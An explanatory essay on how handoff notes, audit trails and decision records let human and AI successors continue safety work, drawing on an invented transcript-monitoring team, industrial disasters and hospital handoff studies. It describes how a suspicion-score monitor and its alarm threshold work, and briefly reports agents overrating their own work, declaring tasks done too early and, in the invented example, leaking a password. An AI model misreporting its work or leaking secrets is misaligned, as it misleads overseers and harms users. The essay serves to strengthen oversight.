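# Records that let human and AI successors continue safety work

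## What a successor lacks and what a record can supply

AI safety work includes testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour, monitoring them in use and fixing the faults that turn up. Much of it takes months or years, and most of the people and AI systems working on it leave before it is finished. Engineers change jobs, go on leave or finish a shift. AI systems, which now do a good part of the work, stop and start far more often. Their successors depend largely on what they wrote down. Hospitals, factories and software teams faced this problem long before AI laboratories did.

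The *predecessor* is the person or AI instance that stops work on a task, and the *successor* is the one that continues it. A *handoff* (British sources write "handover") is the transfer of the unfinished work, and responsibility for it, from predecessor to successor. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, use similar terms for AI coding agents. They point out that the usual tests of such agents have one agent do one task without interruption, whereas in real software work people interrupt tasks, reassign them and pick them up half done.

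### Why an AI agent starts with nothing

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the *harness*, carries out the actions it requests. The harness also starts the model's sessions and gives it tools, files and instructions. The agent's *trajectory*, which many sources call a "trace" or "transcript", is the full sequence of its reasoning, actions and tool outputs on a task.

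A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its *context window*, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, the company's current Claude models hold up to a million tokens, but accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

A new session starts with only what the harness loads into its context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. When Anthropic had Claude build a large web application over many sessions, some sessions ran out of room in the middle of a feature and left it half built and undocumented. The next session had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the application to work again. Later in the project, a new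 session would see that a good deal already worked and wrongly declare the job done.

Harnesses can postpone the break through *compaction*, which replaces an agent's earlier working history with a shorter version, usually a summary, so that the agent can continue. The summary may drop a rule that the agent was supposed to keep. Alternatively, the harness can do a reset, clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with a written handoff. Anthropic needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it tended to wrap up early as it neared what it took to be its limit. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so Anthropic dropped the resets. Better models therefore need fewer handoffs within one task.

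Long efforts still need successors. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) mentions a compiler that Claude built over roughly 2,000 sessions. Developers also retire models. Anthropic has already deprecated Sonnet 4.5, and AWS's model card *Claude Fable 5* lists a launch date of June 9, 2026 and an end-of-life date no earlier than June 9, 2027. An effort that lasts several years will probably pass to different models as well as to fresh instances of the same one.

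### A running example (invented)

A company lets AI coding agents work on its software. A small team runs a monitor, a program that reads each agent's transcript and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches the alarm threshold, a person reads the transcript.

Until March the threshold was 70. That month an agent copied a password into a public file. The monitor scored the transcript 62, so no alarm went off, and the team lowered the threshold to 55. False alarms then rose, and the team traced most of them to a nightly job in which agents replace expired test passwords, which is harmless but looks a lot like theft.

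The team then began re-evaluating the monitor at the new threshold on 400 transcripts that people had already labelled, 200 harmless and 200 harmful. It has run the harmless half but not the harmful half, and got 30 false alarms, 24 of them from the nightly job. Nobody may raise the threshold until the evaluation lead, who is responsible for the monitor's test results, signs off.

### Three purposes of a record

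An auditor who comes to this team wants to know who changed the threshold, when, and with what authority. For that, the auditor needs an *audit trail*, a dated record of who did what and on what grounds, complete enough for someone else to reconstruct the events. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from an ordinary log, whose entries help a developer during an incident and are not guaranteed to be complete. An audit record has to serve someone who arrives long afterwards, perhaps with only partial access to the system, so it needs a fixed structure and protection against tampering.

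Audit trails should be detailed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Audit trails also have to be recorded as the work happens. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that if nobody stored where a memory entry came from, an auditor can inspect its current value but cannot trace how it led to an action.

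A *handoff note* is more useful than a full record to a successor that has to continue the work. It is a short text, written for the successor, that covers the current state, the open work and the known risks, and it should leave out the rest. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tests one arrangement that separates the two documents completely. A model summarizes a coding agent's trajectory for the agent that will continue, and the full trajectory goes into an audit file which that agent never sees.

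There is some evidence that showing a successor the whole archive can do harm. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that stored what had worked and consulted it later. Partway through, the rules reversed, so the stored successes pointed to wrong actions. With every old entry still in view, the agent succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% with no memory. When the system hid contradicted entries from the agent but kept them in an archive for audit, success rose to 95%. These runs used a fixed program in place of a language model. A real model might discount an old entry because of its date, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much, though its direction is plausible.

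The remaining purpose is to let a later reader reopen a decision. Suppose someone with a better monitor wonders a year later whether 55 still makes sense. By then the handoff note is out of date, and the audit trail may show the change but not the reasons for it. This reader needs a *decision record*, a short document that describes one decision and its context, reasons and consequences. Software engineers call theirs architecture decision records, or ADRs. The options the team rejected matter as much as the one it chose, because new facts may have made one of them worth reconsidering.

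In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) think one document can rarely do all of this, at least for agent traces. A full trajectory may expose sensitive data, while a short summary may omit the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. They recommend giving different readers different views, all tied to the same source record. For the monitoring team, that would mean a handoff note with one line on the threshold and a pointer to the decision record, which points to the incident in the audit trail.

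### How a complete log can fail a successor

Suppose the team has no handoff note but keeps a complete and accurate log of every alarm, change and message. By June the log has 40,000 lines. The missed incident is on line 5,800, under a ticket number. The change from 70 to 55 is on line 6,112. The evaluation lead's ruling is on line 9,480, in a message about something else.

The successor wants to know whether they may raise the threshold. To find out from the log, they must find a ruling that they do not know exists, then read the other 30,520 lines to make sure that nobody has lifted it. The log records events, not whether something is still forbidden or half finished. It also has no entries for the 200 transcripts that nobody has run.

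Real trajectories are long enough for this to matter. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts the length of a long task at more than 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. In KC and Budathoki's experiments, the successor's median opening prompt was 87,000 characters long with the predecessor's raw trace and about 10,000 with notes instead.

Besides being long, logs don't distinguish important choices from routine ones. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents almost daily. All of them had difficulty reconstructing what an agent had chosen and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had set a sample size to 20 instead of 2,000. A log lists such a choice in chronological order among thousands of routine steps, with nothing to show that the result's validity depends on it.

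Suh and colleagues then built a tool that displays a run as a tree of decisions, gives the reason for each abandoned path, and marks those the agent only postponed. Fourteen researchers reviewed one run with the tool and another in an ordinary chat workspace. With the tree, they reported better understanding of the agent's decisions and less effort. The group was small and the results are self-reported, but access to the transcript cannot explain the difference, because the researchers had the complete transcript both times.

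A complete log can be useful. In KC and Budathoki's main study, all three successor models solved the largest share of tasks when they had the raw trace, ahead of either kind of notes. Each task was a single programming problem, with a history short enough for the successor to take in all at once. A log of the monitoring team's three months of work would be too long for that.

### What the successor needs

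A successor obviously needs to know the current state of the work: the threshold is 55, the nightly job causes most of the known false alarms, and the re-evaluation has covered 200 of the 400 transcripts. The successor also needs to know what remains, which here is running the harmful half and dealing with the nightly job. A list of finished work does not show what remains, as shown by the Claude sessions that declared the work complete too early.

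The successor also needs to know the reasons for the predecessor's decisions, including why the predecessor abandoned some approaches. Mishra-Sharma had Claude keep a progress file while it wrote a physics program, and advises listing failed approaches and why they failed. A typical entry might give the numerical method the agent tried, why it did not work for the equations, and which method replaced it. Without such entries, later sessions repeat the same failed attempts.

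A successor also needs to know about *blockers*, unresolved conditions that forbid an action until someone with authority resolves them, such as the evaluation lead's pending sign-off. Handoff formats can easily omit these. The structured notes that KC and Budathoki designed have fields for changed files, test results, remaining uncertainty, possible rollbacks and the recommended next action, but none for what the successor may not do. That hardly matters when an agent is fixing a bug in a benchmark, which needs nobody's permission, but it matters a great deal in safety work. Even a clearly written restriction only informs the successor and does not prevent the action. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that the agent treats instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and that blocking an action for certain requires a separate mechanism in the harness.

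Finally, the successor needs the evidence behind each claim, because a predecessor can be wrong about its own work. Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. A successor can check a record like "30 false alarms in 200 harmless transcripts, results in this file", but can do little with "Re-evaluation going well".

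The evidence in a record can be false even when the record is complete in form, so completeness is separate from *fidelity*, which is whether the record matches what happened. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case from a test of airline customer-service agents. To grade an agent, the test software replays the correct actions through the same function that records the agent's own, so the grader's actions end up in the agent's record. This had happened in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record still contained the full correct sequence of actions.

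Some of what the predecessor knows will not fit under any of these headings. This includes *tacit knowledge*, which is know-how that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot, such as an experienced reviewer's sense of which alarms to investigate further.

### What the code and settings leave out

Now suppose that a successor, a new engineer or a fresh AI instance, takes over the monitor in June with only the code, the settings and the output file of the evaluation script. The task is to reduce false alarms. Several mistakes are likely:

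- The successor takes 55 for an arbitrary or careless setting and puts it back to 70. A transcript like the one in March, with a score of 62, would again raise no alarm.
- They blame the threshold for the false alarms. Separate treatment of the nightly job could remove 24 of the 30 and leave the threshold alone.
- They take the output file for a finished evaluation. It contains plenty of false alarms and no missed incidents, which looks like a strong case for a higher threshold. It contains no missed incidents because nobody has run the harmful transcripts.
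- They ask nobody. The threshold is one number in a settings file that the successor has permission to edit, and the evaluation lead's name appears nowhere near it.

These mistakes reinforce each other. A conscientious successor could check the number against the data, find that the data supported changing it, and make the change with a tidy explanation.

The successor could recover some of the missing knowledge with extra work. They would discover the nightly job by reading enough false alarms, and would find the 200 transcripts still waiting by looking closely at the evaluation script. KC and Budathoki call the work of such rediscovery *handoff debt*. But studying the code would not reveal the sign-off condition or the incident that led to it, which exist only in people's memories unless someone wrote them down.

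## Recording the current state: shift handoffs in industry and medicine

Staff on oil platforms and in refineries and hospitals hand over unfinished work every day, and their mistakes can kill people. They have long experience with recording the current state of the work, which is the most basic part of the record. After a disaster, investigators reconstruct in detail what the incoming shift knew and what nobody had told them.

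### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people, two of them rescuers. The judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarizes its findings.

The platform had two pumps, A and B, that pushed condensate (a liquid mixture of light hydrocarbons such as propane) into the export pipeline. On 6 July pump A was out of service for maintenance. The day shift had also removed its relief valve, which protects against excess pressure, to test it, and had loosely fitted a metal plate over the opening. The valve was ready to go back that day, but according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) the fitter had no equipment to hoist it into place. The day shift left the job for the morning. During the night pump B failed, and the night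 shift started pump A to keep production going. Condensate leaked out at the plate and ignited.

The platform had a written system that should have prevented this. Before maintenance, workers needed a permit to work, a form that authorizes one job and warns the control room about the equipment involved. Pump A had two permits, one for the pump repair and one for the valve test. Neither referred to the other, and staff had probably filed one in the control room and the other in the Safety Office. The night shift knew only about the pump repair. The Loss Prevention Bulletin adds that the planned overhaul of the pump had not started, so from what the night shift knew, the pump was probably fit to run. At the handoff the two shifts discussed the pump but not the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log had an entry about the valve. The plate was also hard to see from the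 pump.

So a written record of the open valve job existed, but staff filed the permits by job, and the night shift had a question about a piece of equipment. To answer it, they would have had to know that a second permit existed and look for it.

More writing would not have helped if it had been too general. *Piper Alpha Lessons for Life Cycle Safety Management* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) mentions that in the handoff notes of 5 July, the day before the disaster, staff recorded that the plant was running well. That may have been true, but the next shift could not learn anything about a particular pump from it.

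The handoff was one failure among many. In a 2018 speech, Cullen said that the platform had no set procedure for handoffs and little or no monitoring of them. He said the permit system was "being operated routinely in a casual and unsafe manner". Nine months before the disaster, a rigger had died in an accident partly because the night shift lacked information from the day shift. A board of inquiry investigated, but its report did not examine the quality of the handoff between the maintenance leads.

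A control room log entry about the valve would probably have prevented the first explosion, but it would not have fixed the weaknesses that let an explosion destroy the platform. Staff had switched the diesel fire pumps to manual because divers were in the water, and after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps. About half the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit module were also blocked. Neighbouring platforms took 30 to 60 minutes to shut down, while the pipelines fed the fire. Managers had rejected undersea isolation valves as impractical. In the crew quarters, 81 people died of smoke inhalation while waiting for instructions.

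The account of the valve is a reconstruction. Little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers survived, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*. The inquiry called the leak at the plate the most likely cause.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, gives a detailed account in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). After maintenance, operators were restarting a unit that included a 170-foot tower for separating raffinate, a flammable liquid. They had to fill the bottom of the tower, heat the liquid and let the heavier part flow out to storage.

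The night shift started the job and left the rest for the day shift. The night lead operator filled the equipment from a small control room nearby, without using the written startup procedure or ticking off the steps he had completed. He went home about an hour before his shift ended, after briefly telling his supervisor and the night board operator what he had done. (A board operator runs the plant from screens in the central control room.) The entry in the central log was one line: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the name of the unit, and to "pack" equipment meant to fill it. Elsewhere, the Board's report gives the entry as "ISOM: Packed raff with raff." A reader of either version could learn that the unit contained raffinate, but not how much or where.

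The day board operator arrived shortly after six. The night board operator had not filled the tower himself and could add little to the log. The day operator concluded from the log entry that only the tower contained liquid, but the heat exchangers and pipes were also full. The entry also left out the level in the tower, the steps already completed and the valve positions. The startup procedure covered only a continuous startup, so it had no instructions for stopping halfway and letting another crew resume.

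Other messages were lost or misunderstood that morning. Shift directors left a meeting understanding that the startup would not go ahead, because the storage tanks seemed to be full, but nobody told the unit's operators. The lead operator then told the board operator by phone and radio how to route the liquid, and nobody wrote the instructions down. The board operator understood that he should not send heavy raffinate to storage, so he kept the outlet valve shut. The lead operator thought he had given a different instruction, about the light raffinate. For about three hours, liquid flowed into the tower and almost none flowed out.

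A better log would have helped only partly, because the operators' instruments were wrong. The level gauge covered a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. When the night shift stopped filling, the gauge showed 99%, which should have meant about 9 feet, but the liquid was at about 13 feet. Even a conscientious night operator would have passed on the wrong level. A backup alarm also failed to go off, and the operators couldn't have logged the failure because nobody noticed it. By 1:04 p.m. the gauge showed 78% and falling, while the real level was 158 feet.

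Still, a fuller entry might have made the day operator more suspicious. In earlier startups he had seen the tower level drop as liquid filled the connected equipment, so a falling reading looked normal to him. If he had known that the equipment was already full this time, he would have had less reason to expect a drop.

Some of the completed paperwork was false. A supervisor told technicians to stop checking the alarms because there was no time, then initialled the checks as done. Operators had reported a faulty pressure valve to another supervisor, who still signed that all control valves worked. Anyone who relied on the signed procedure would have been worse informed than someone who asked the technicians.

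The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found many other causes. The day board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. He was running three units, which BP estimated took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even when nothing unusual was happening. The only supervisor who knew the unit left mid-morning for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. The control system showed the flow into and out of the unit on separate screens. Operators had let the liquid rise above the gauge's range in 15 of the last 19 startups, including the one on 23 March, and managers had investigated none of the earlier cases. All 15 deaths occurred in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the unit, the nearest only 121 feet from the stack where the liquid came out.

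BP had no policy on shift communication at Texas City, although its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had studied its own handoffs and written one.

At both sites, the missing information concerned a half-finished job, and the person who knew about it did not speak directly to the person who was about to act on the equipment. This is probably a common way for handoffs to fail, but two disasters cannot show how common, because investigators study the poor logs that preceded an explosion and not the thousands that preceded an ordinary day. Measuring how much a better record helps requires comparing handoffs with and without it, and most of these comparisons come from hospitals.

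### How much survives repeated handoffs

Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental comparison of handover methods*, had junior doctors in Britain pass on information about 12 simulated patients. One doctor handed the patients to a second, the second to a third, and so on through five handoffs. The researchers compared three methods and scored how much information was left at the end:

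| Method | Information retained after five handoffs |
|---|---|
| Speech only | 2.5% |
| Speech, with the receiver taking notes | 85.5% |
| Printed sheet with all the patient information | 99% |

If the doctors lost the same share of information at each handoff, those who only spoke passed on a little under half of what they had heard each time, and those who took notes passed on about 97%. A 3% loss is easy to overlook, but at that rate only a little over half the information would survive 20 handoffs, and a long project can easily have that many. The printed sheet did better because nobody had to restate its contents. This suggests that a successor who updates a handoff note should keep the predecessor's figures and wording where they still hold, rather than summarize the old note again.

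The experiment doesn't show that printed sheets make patients safer. The patients were imaginary, so there were no outcomes to measure. On a real ward, a doctor who forgot something could look at the chart, ask a nurse or examine the patient. The design also favored the printed sheet, which contained all the information from the start. Bhabra and colleagues called the scenario artificial and warned that the printed method works only if someone keeps the sheet up to date. They could not test this because the patients' condition never changed.

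### I-PASS

A printed sheet can preserve everything on it and still omit what matters. Amy Starmer, Christopher Landrigan and other paediatricians therefore developed I-PASS, a standard structure for both spoken and written handoffs. Each letter stands for a field. Suppose a night doctor is taking over the care of a child with asthma (an invented case):

- *Illness severity* is a judgement of how sick the patient is. This child is a "watcher", someone who is not in danger now but could get worse. The field comes first, so that the night doctor knows whom to worry about.
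- The *patient summary* covers why the child is in hospital, what has happened since and what the treatment plan is.
- The *action list* contains the tasks for the coming shift, such as checking the child's oxygen level at ten o'clock.
- *Situational awareness and contingency planning* covers what might go wrong and what to do then. If the child needs the inhaler more than every two hours, for example, the night doctor should call intensive care.
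- *Synthesis by receiver* is a read-back, in which the night doctor repeats the main points so that the day doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

The first four can go on paper in advance. The last requires the receiver to respond and the giver to be there to listen.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Landrigan and colleagues, 2014) reports the main test of I-PASS, which covered 10,740 admissions to the children's departments of nine hospitals. The researchers monitored care for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then monitored care for another six.

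| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events (injuries from errors) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%, or roughly one fewer injury for every 70 admissions. Handoffs took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4). Residents, the doctors in training who did the handoffs, spent no less time with patients and their families.

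These results are impressive, but the study had no control group of hospitals that carried on as usual, so anything else that made care safer over the same period would look like an effect of I-PASS. If patients had been healthier in the second period, or staff had recorded fewer injuries of every kind, non-preventable events would probably have fallen too, but the table shows that they barely changed. The season is also an unlikely explanation, because the two monitoring periods began a year apart. A general push for safety at these hospitals is harder to rule out, because it too would mainly reduce preventable harm.

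It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the five fields. According to Harvard Medical School, the programme also trained residents, provided computer tools, had senior doctors observe handoffs, and campaigned to make I-PASS part of the hospital's culture. Residents may well prepare more carefully when a senior doctor is listening, whatever form they use. Their communication improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. The other three may have had too few patients for a real effect to show, or fuller handoffs there may not have prevented many errors.

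A later study tried the programme with both adults and children in 32 hospitals of various kinds, with less outside support. Harvard Medical School reports that adverse events fell by 47%. The share of complete written handoffs rose from 10% to 74%, and of complete spoken ones from 20% to 66%. This makes it less likely that I-PASS suits only large children's hospitals. But this study, too, was a before-and-after comparison, and supervising doctors at the participating hospitals collected the handoff data. Landrigan and Starmer also hold equity in a company that helps hospitals adopt I-PASS. I would not read the larger percentage as evidence that the programme works better in ordinary hospitals than in the first nine.

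### What happens without the rest of the programme

*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital medicine group in Atlanta that could not manage the full I-PASS programme. Instead, the group put an I-PASS template into the electronic patient record and replaced the handoff conversation with a chat message. Of the staff who answered a survey, 79% were satisfied with shift handoffs, but staff used the written template only 45% of the time and stopped using it when the pilot ended.

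The researchers then interviewed 13 of the clinicians. Several objected that they had to fill in the template for every patient, including stable ones, and that much of its content was already in the chart. One said that night staff might cover 100 patients and mainly needed to know which ones the day team was worried about. Some colleagues completed the form on their first day and never updated it. Other interviewees doubted that the night staff read it, and preferred the chat, where they could see that someone had received the message.

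The evidence comes from a few interviews at one hospital, with no measurement of errors, and the hospital's experienced doctors may have needed a template less than residents do. But the complaints are plausible, and most would apply equally to a software team. People will not keep filling in a form if it requires the same detail about everything, repeats what is in another system, and they see no sign that anyone reads it.

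An audit in Khartoum gives an idea of what people leave out of handoffs when nobody prompts them. For *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) observed 55 spoken handoffs, ran short daily training sessions for about two weeks, and observed another 50 a month later.

| Field mentioned | Before training | After training |
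|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | 40% | 86% |
| Patient summary | 67% | 88% |
| Action plan | 100% | 100% |
| Situational awareness | 36% | 84% |
| Synthesis by receiver | 67% | 96% |

Even before the training, the doctors always passed on tasks, but they usually didn't say how worried the next doctor should be or what might go wrong. The observers knew the purpose of the audit and recorded only whether a doctor mentioned a field, not whether the information was right. Osman Ahmed and colleagues did not measure errors or injuries, so the audit cannot show that patients became safer. The first column is probably more useful to anyone designing a handoff form, because it shows that prompts for severity and risk could have improved handoffs on this ward, while a prompt for tasks would have changed nothing.

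### Do handoffs themselves do harm?

If every handoff loses information, it might be safest to have as few as possible. Surgery is a good place to test this, because an anaesthetist can either stay until the end of a long operation or hand the patient to a colleague.

*Association Between Handover of Anesthesia Care and Adverse Postoperative Outcomes Among Patients Undergoing Major Surgery* (Jones et al., JAMA, 2018), an observational study of about 313,000 adults who had major surgery in Ontario, suggested that handoffs between anaesthetists during surgery are dangerous. In 5,941 operations the first anaesthetist handed over completely and did not return. Within 30 days, 44% of those patients had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. Adjusting for known differences between the groups reduced the gap to 6.8 percentage points.

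An operation that runs into difficulties takes longer, so it is more likely to outlast the anaesthetist's shift. The difficulties could then cause both the handoff and the bad outcome. Researchers can adjust for the patient's age or the type of surgery, but hospital records may contain little about how the operation was going when the handoff happened.

The HandiCAP trial removed this problem by assigning handoffs at random. Meersch and colleagues published it in JAMA in 2022 as *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality, Readmission, or Postoperative Complications Among Adults*. They randomized 1,817 patients at 12 German centres, nearly all with serious existing illness, to have either one anaesthetist throughout or a complete handoff to another. The outcome was again death, readmission or serious complications within 30 days, and it occurred in 30% of patients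 with a handoff and 33% of those without. The difference was 2.5 points in favour of handoffs, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.8 points fewer bad outcomes to 1.9 points more.

The trial's interval excludes an increase of 6.8 points, but the difference it found could easily be chance, so it does not show that handoffs are good for patients. The two studies covered different countries and patients, so they do not directly contradict each other, but I think the most likely explanation is that much of the harm in the Ontario data came from the kind of operation in which handoffs happen. The studies supporting I-PASS also lacked randomization. Their before-and-after design avoids this particular bias, because the hospitals compared whole periods and did not single out patients who had a handoff, but it has the weaknesses described above.

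It is unclear how far HandiCAP applies outside the operating theatre. An incoming anaesthetist is a trained specialist who can see the patient, the monitors and the record of drugs given, and the same surgeons keep working throughout. Almost everything about the current state is in the room. On Piper Alpha the important fact was out of sight, and at Texas City the instruments were misleading. This suggests that changing the person in charge does little harm when the successor can observe the state directly, and that the written record matters most when they cannot. The monitoring team's successor cannot directly observe the state of the half-finished evaluation or the pending sign-off.

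### Which fields suit a long technical project

The monitoring team from the running example could fill in the I-PASS fields like this:

| Field | Entry in the team's handoff note |
|---|---|
| Severity | The monitor is running, but nobody has measured how many harmful transcripts it misses at the new threshold. |
| Summary | Threshold 55 since March, previously 70. 30 false alarms in 200 harmless transcripts, 24 of them from the nightly job. |
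| Actions | Run the 200 harmful transcripts. Find a separate treatment for the nightly job. |
| Contingencies | If reviewers cannot keep up with the alarms, deal with the nightly job first and tell the evaluation lead. |
| Synthesis | The successor writes down what they plan to do first, and someone who knows the work checks it. |

The action list carries over almost unchanged, though it needs to be more precise than on a ward. "Finish the evaluation" would leave the successor to guess which parts remain. An entry for a paused task should record where the predecessor stopped and anything they left in an unusual condition, since the operators at Texas City lacked this information.

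A project handoff should also rate severity, but the rating should apply to each open item rather than to the project as a whole. A night doctor needs one label per patient because they have many patients, whereas a successor has one project with many open items, of which perhaps two are dangerous. The dangerous items should come first, and routine ones need a line at most, as the clinicians in Atlanta wanted for their stable patients.

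The summary needs more adaptation. A ward summary only has to last until the next shift, and a doctor who doubts it can examine the patient. A project summary may sit in a file for months while the work changes, so each figure needs a date and a pointer to its source. For instance, the 30 false alarms came from one version of the monitor and one set of transcripts, and a successor who has changed either should not rely on that number.

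I-PASS has no field for what the successor may not do, and neither do KC and Budathoki's structured notes for AI agents. Hospitals can often manage without one because standing restrictions, such as an order not to resuscitate, are in the patient's record. Piper Alpha used permits to record such restrictions, but the night shift did not see the relevant one. The monitoring team's note should give the evaluation lead's sign-off its own line, and the settings file should refer to it next to the threshold, where anyone about to change the number would see it.

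The read-back does not work in its original form if the predecessor has left the company or was an AI session that has ended. Another person can check the successor's plan but may not know what the predecessor knew.

Contingency planning is the hardest field to extend over months. A day doctor can list the two or three things most likely to go wrong with an asthma patient overnight, but the monitoring team cannot list everything that might happen to its monitor in a year. A new kind of agent may appear, or the company may replace the nightly job, and no "if this, then that" line will cover it. The successor will then need to know why the team chose 55 as the threshold to work out whether it is still right.

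## Recording why: decision records

The monitor's settings file contains the number 55. A successor can learn from it what the team chose, but not which alternatives the team rejected or what new fact should make someone reconsider. Most code has this gap because it doesn't include the rejected options.

Michael Nygard described the consequences in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post on the blog of the software company Cognitect. A newcomer who doesn't know the reasons for a puzzling decision must either accept or change it blindly. Accepting it is harmless while the decision still suits the circumstances, but a team that accepts too many decisions it doesn't understand becomes afraid to change anything. Changing it blindly, as the successor who puts the threshold back to 70 does, can do damage that nobody notices at first, for instance if the old choice met a requirement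 that no test covers.

AI coding agents tend to accept past decisions blindly. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), Zhu, Xu and colleagues gave four agents programming tasks with two equally correct solutions, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. With no existing examples to copy, all four agents preferred the same solution. When the existing code consistently used the other one, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. They were partly obeying instructions to follow existing conventions, and consistency is usually good in code. But they could not tell from the code whether the old choice was necessary or somebody's habit.

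### From networks of arguments to one-page files

In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems for planning and public policy. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes these systems as recording the issues people raise, the positions they take, and the arguments for and against each position. Rittel thought no objective test could settle a design dispute, so people have to settle it by judgement. According to *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991), the record is therefore a network that includes rejected answers as well as selected ones.

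Software engineers later applied the idea to architecture, the basic structure of a program. Jan Bosch argued in 2004 for documenting an architecture as a set of decisions, and an international standard included the concept in 2011, as van Heesch, Avgeriou and Hilliard recount.

Nygard's post appeared the same year. He wanted the documents to be short, because in his experience nobody reads long ones or keeps them up to date. His architecture decision records (ADRs) run to one or two pages each and have five fields:

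- The *title* is a short noun phrase with a number.
- The *context* describes the facts and pressures behind the decision, in neutral language.
- The *decision* says what the team will do, in full sentences that begin "We will".
- The *status* is "proposed", "accepted", "deprecated" or "superseded".
- The *consequences* include the bad ones.

The team stores the records next to the code. If it changes a decision, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded, with a reference to the replacement. It does not rewrite or delete the old record, because a later reader may need to know the rule that applied at the time. If the monitoring team edited its record whenever the threshold changed, nobody could use the record to work out why a transcript from February with a score of 62 raised no alarm.

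Nygard's format has no field for rejected options, although they were central to Rittel's. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, recommends listing every serious alternative with its pros and cons. It also recommends recording the team's confidence in the decision and any changes that should make the team reconsider it.

### A decision record for the threshold change

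In March the monitoring team might have written this record, which is invented like the rest of the example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | 14. Lower alarm threshold (70 to 55) |
| Decided by | The monitoring team, with the evaluation lead's approval, on 20 March |
| Status | Accepted. See also record 15. |
| Context | On 12 March an agent copied a password into a public file. The monitor scored the transcript 62. The threshold was 70, so no alarm went off. |
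| Decision | We will set the threshold to 55. |
| Rejected: keep 70 | We have no reason to think that the next leak would score higher. |
| Rejected: lower to 60 | When we ran the monitor on the same transcript again, it gave a score of 58. |
| Rejected: a special alarm for passwords in public files | It would catch only this kind of leak. We rejected it as a replacement for a lower threshold and have not tested it as an addition. |
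| Evidence | The incident ticket and the output of both runs. This is one incident. Nobody has measured how many harmful transcripts score below 55, or how many harmless ones score 55 or more. |
| Consequences | Reviewers will have more transcripts to read. If false alarms rise, we should find out what causes them before we change the threshold again. |
| Reopen when | We have results at 55 for all 400 labelled transcripts, 200 harmless and 200 harmful, or someone replaces the model behind the monitor, because its scores may then mean something different. |

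The context field addresses the most dangerous of the successor's likely mistakes, mistaking 55 for a careless setting and restoring 70. Anyone who reads it can see that restoring 70 would let the March transcript through again. The consequences field addresses the second mistake, blaming the threshold for the false alarms. In March the team did not yet know about the nightly job, but it could predict that false alarms would rise and that someone would want to raise the threshold in response.

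A successor might also mistake the half-finished output file for a complete evaluation. The last field lists both halves of the test set, so a reader can compare it with the file and notice that the harmful half is missing. The second field lists names so that the successor knows whom to ask.

The rejected options show the successor that a threshold of 60 might have missed the leak, so they don't propose it as a compromise. The entries should state plainly that the team rejected these options. Chen, Chen and Vong's *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) had three open models improve an AI agent by choosing from 40 possible edits, and showed them which edits had already failed. The models still spent between 28% and 63% of their valid turns on combinations they had already tried. Adding a sentence that said certain edits were already in use or had been tried and rejected reduced repeats by 16 percentage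 points compared with a neutral list of the same edits. Also telling the models not to propose those edits lowered the rate by another 5 points, which could be chance. The models tended to return to their own earlier favourites, so a successor running on the same model as its predecessor may well favour the same bad idea.

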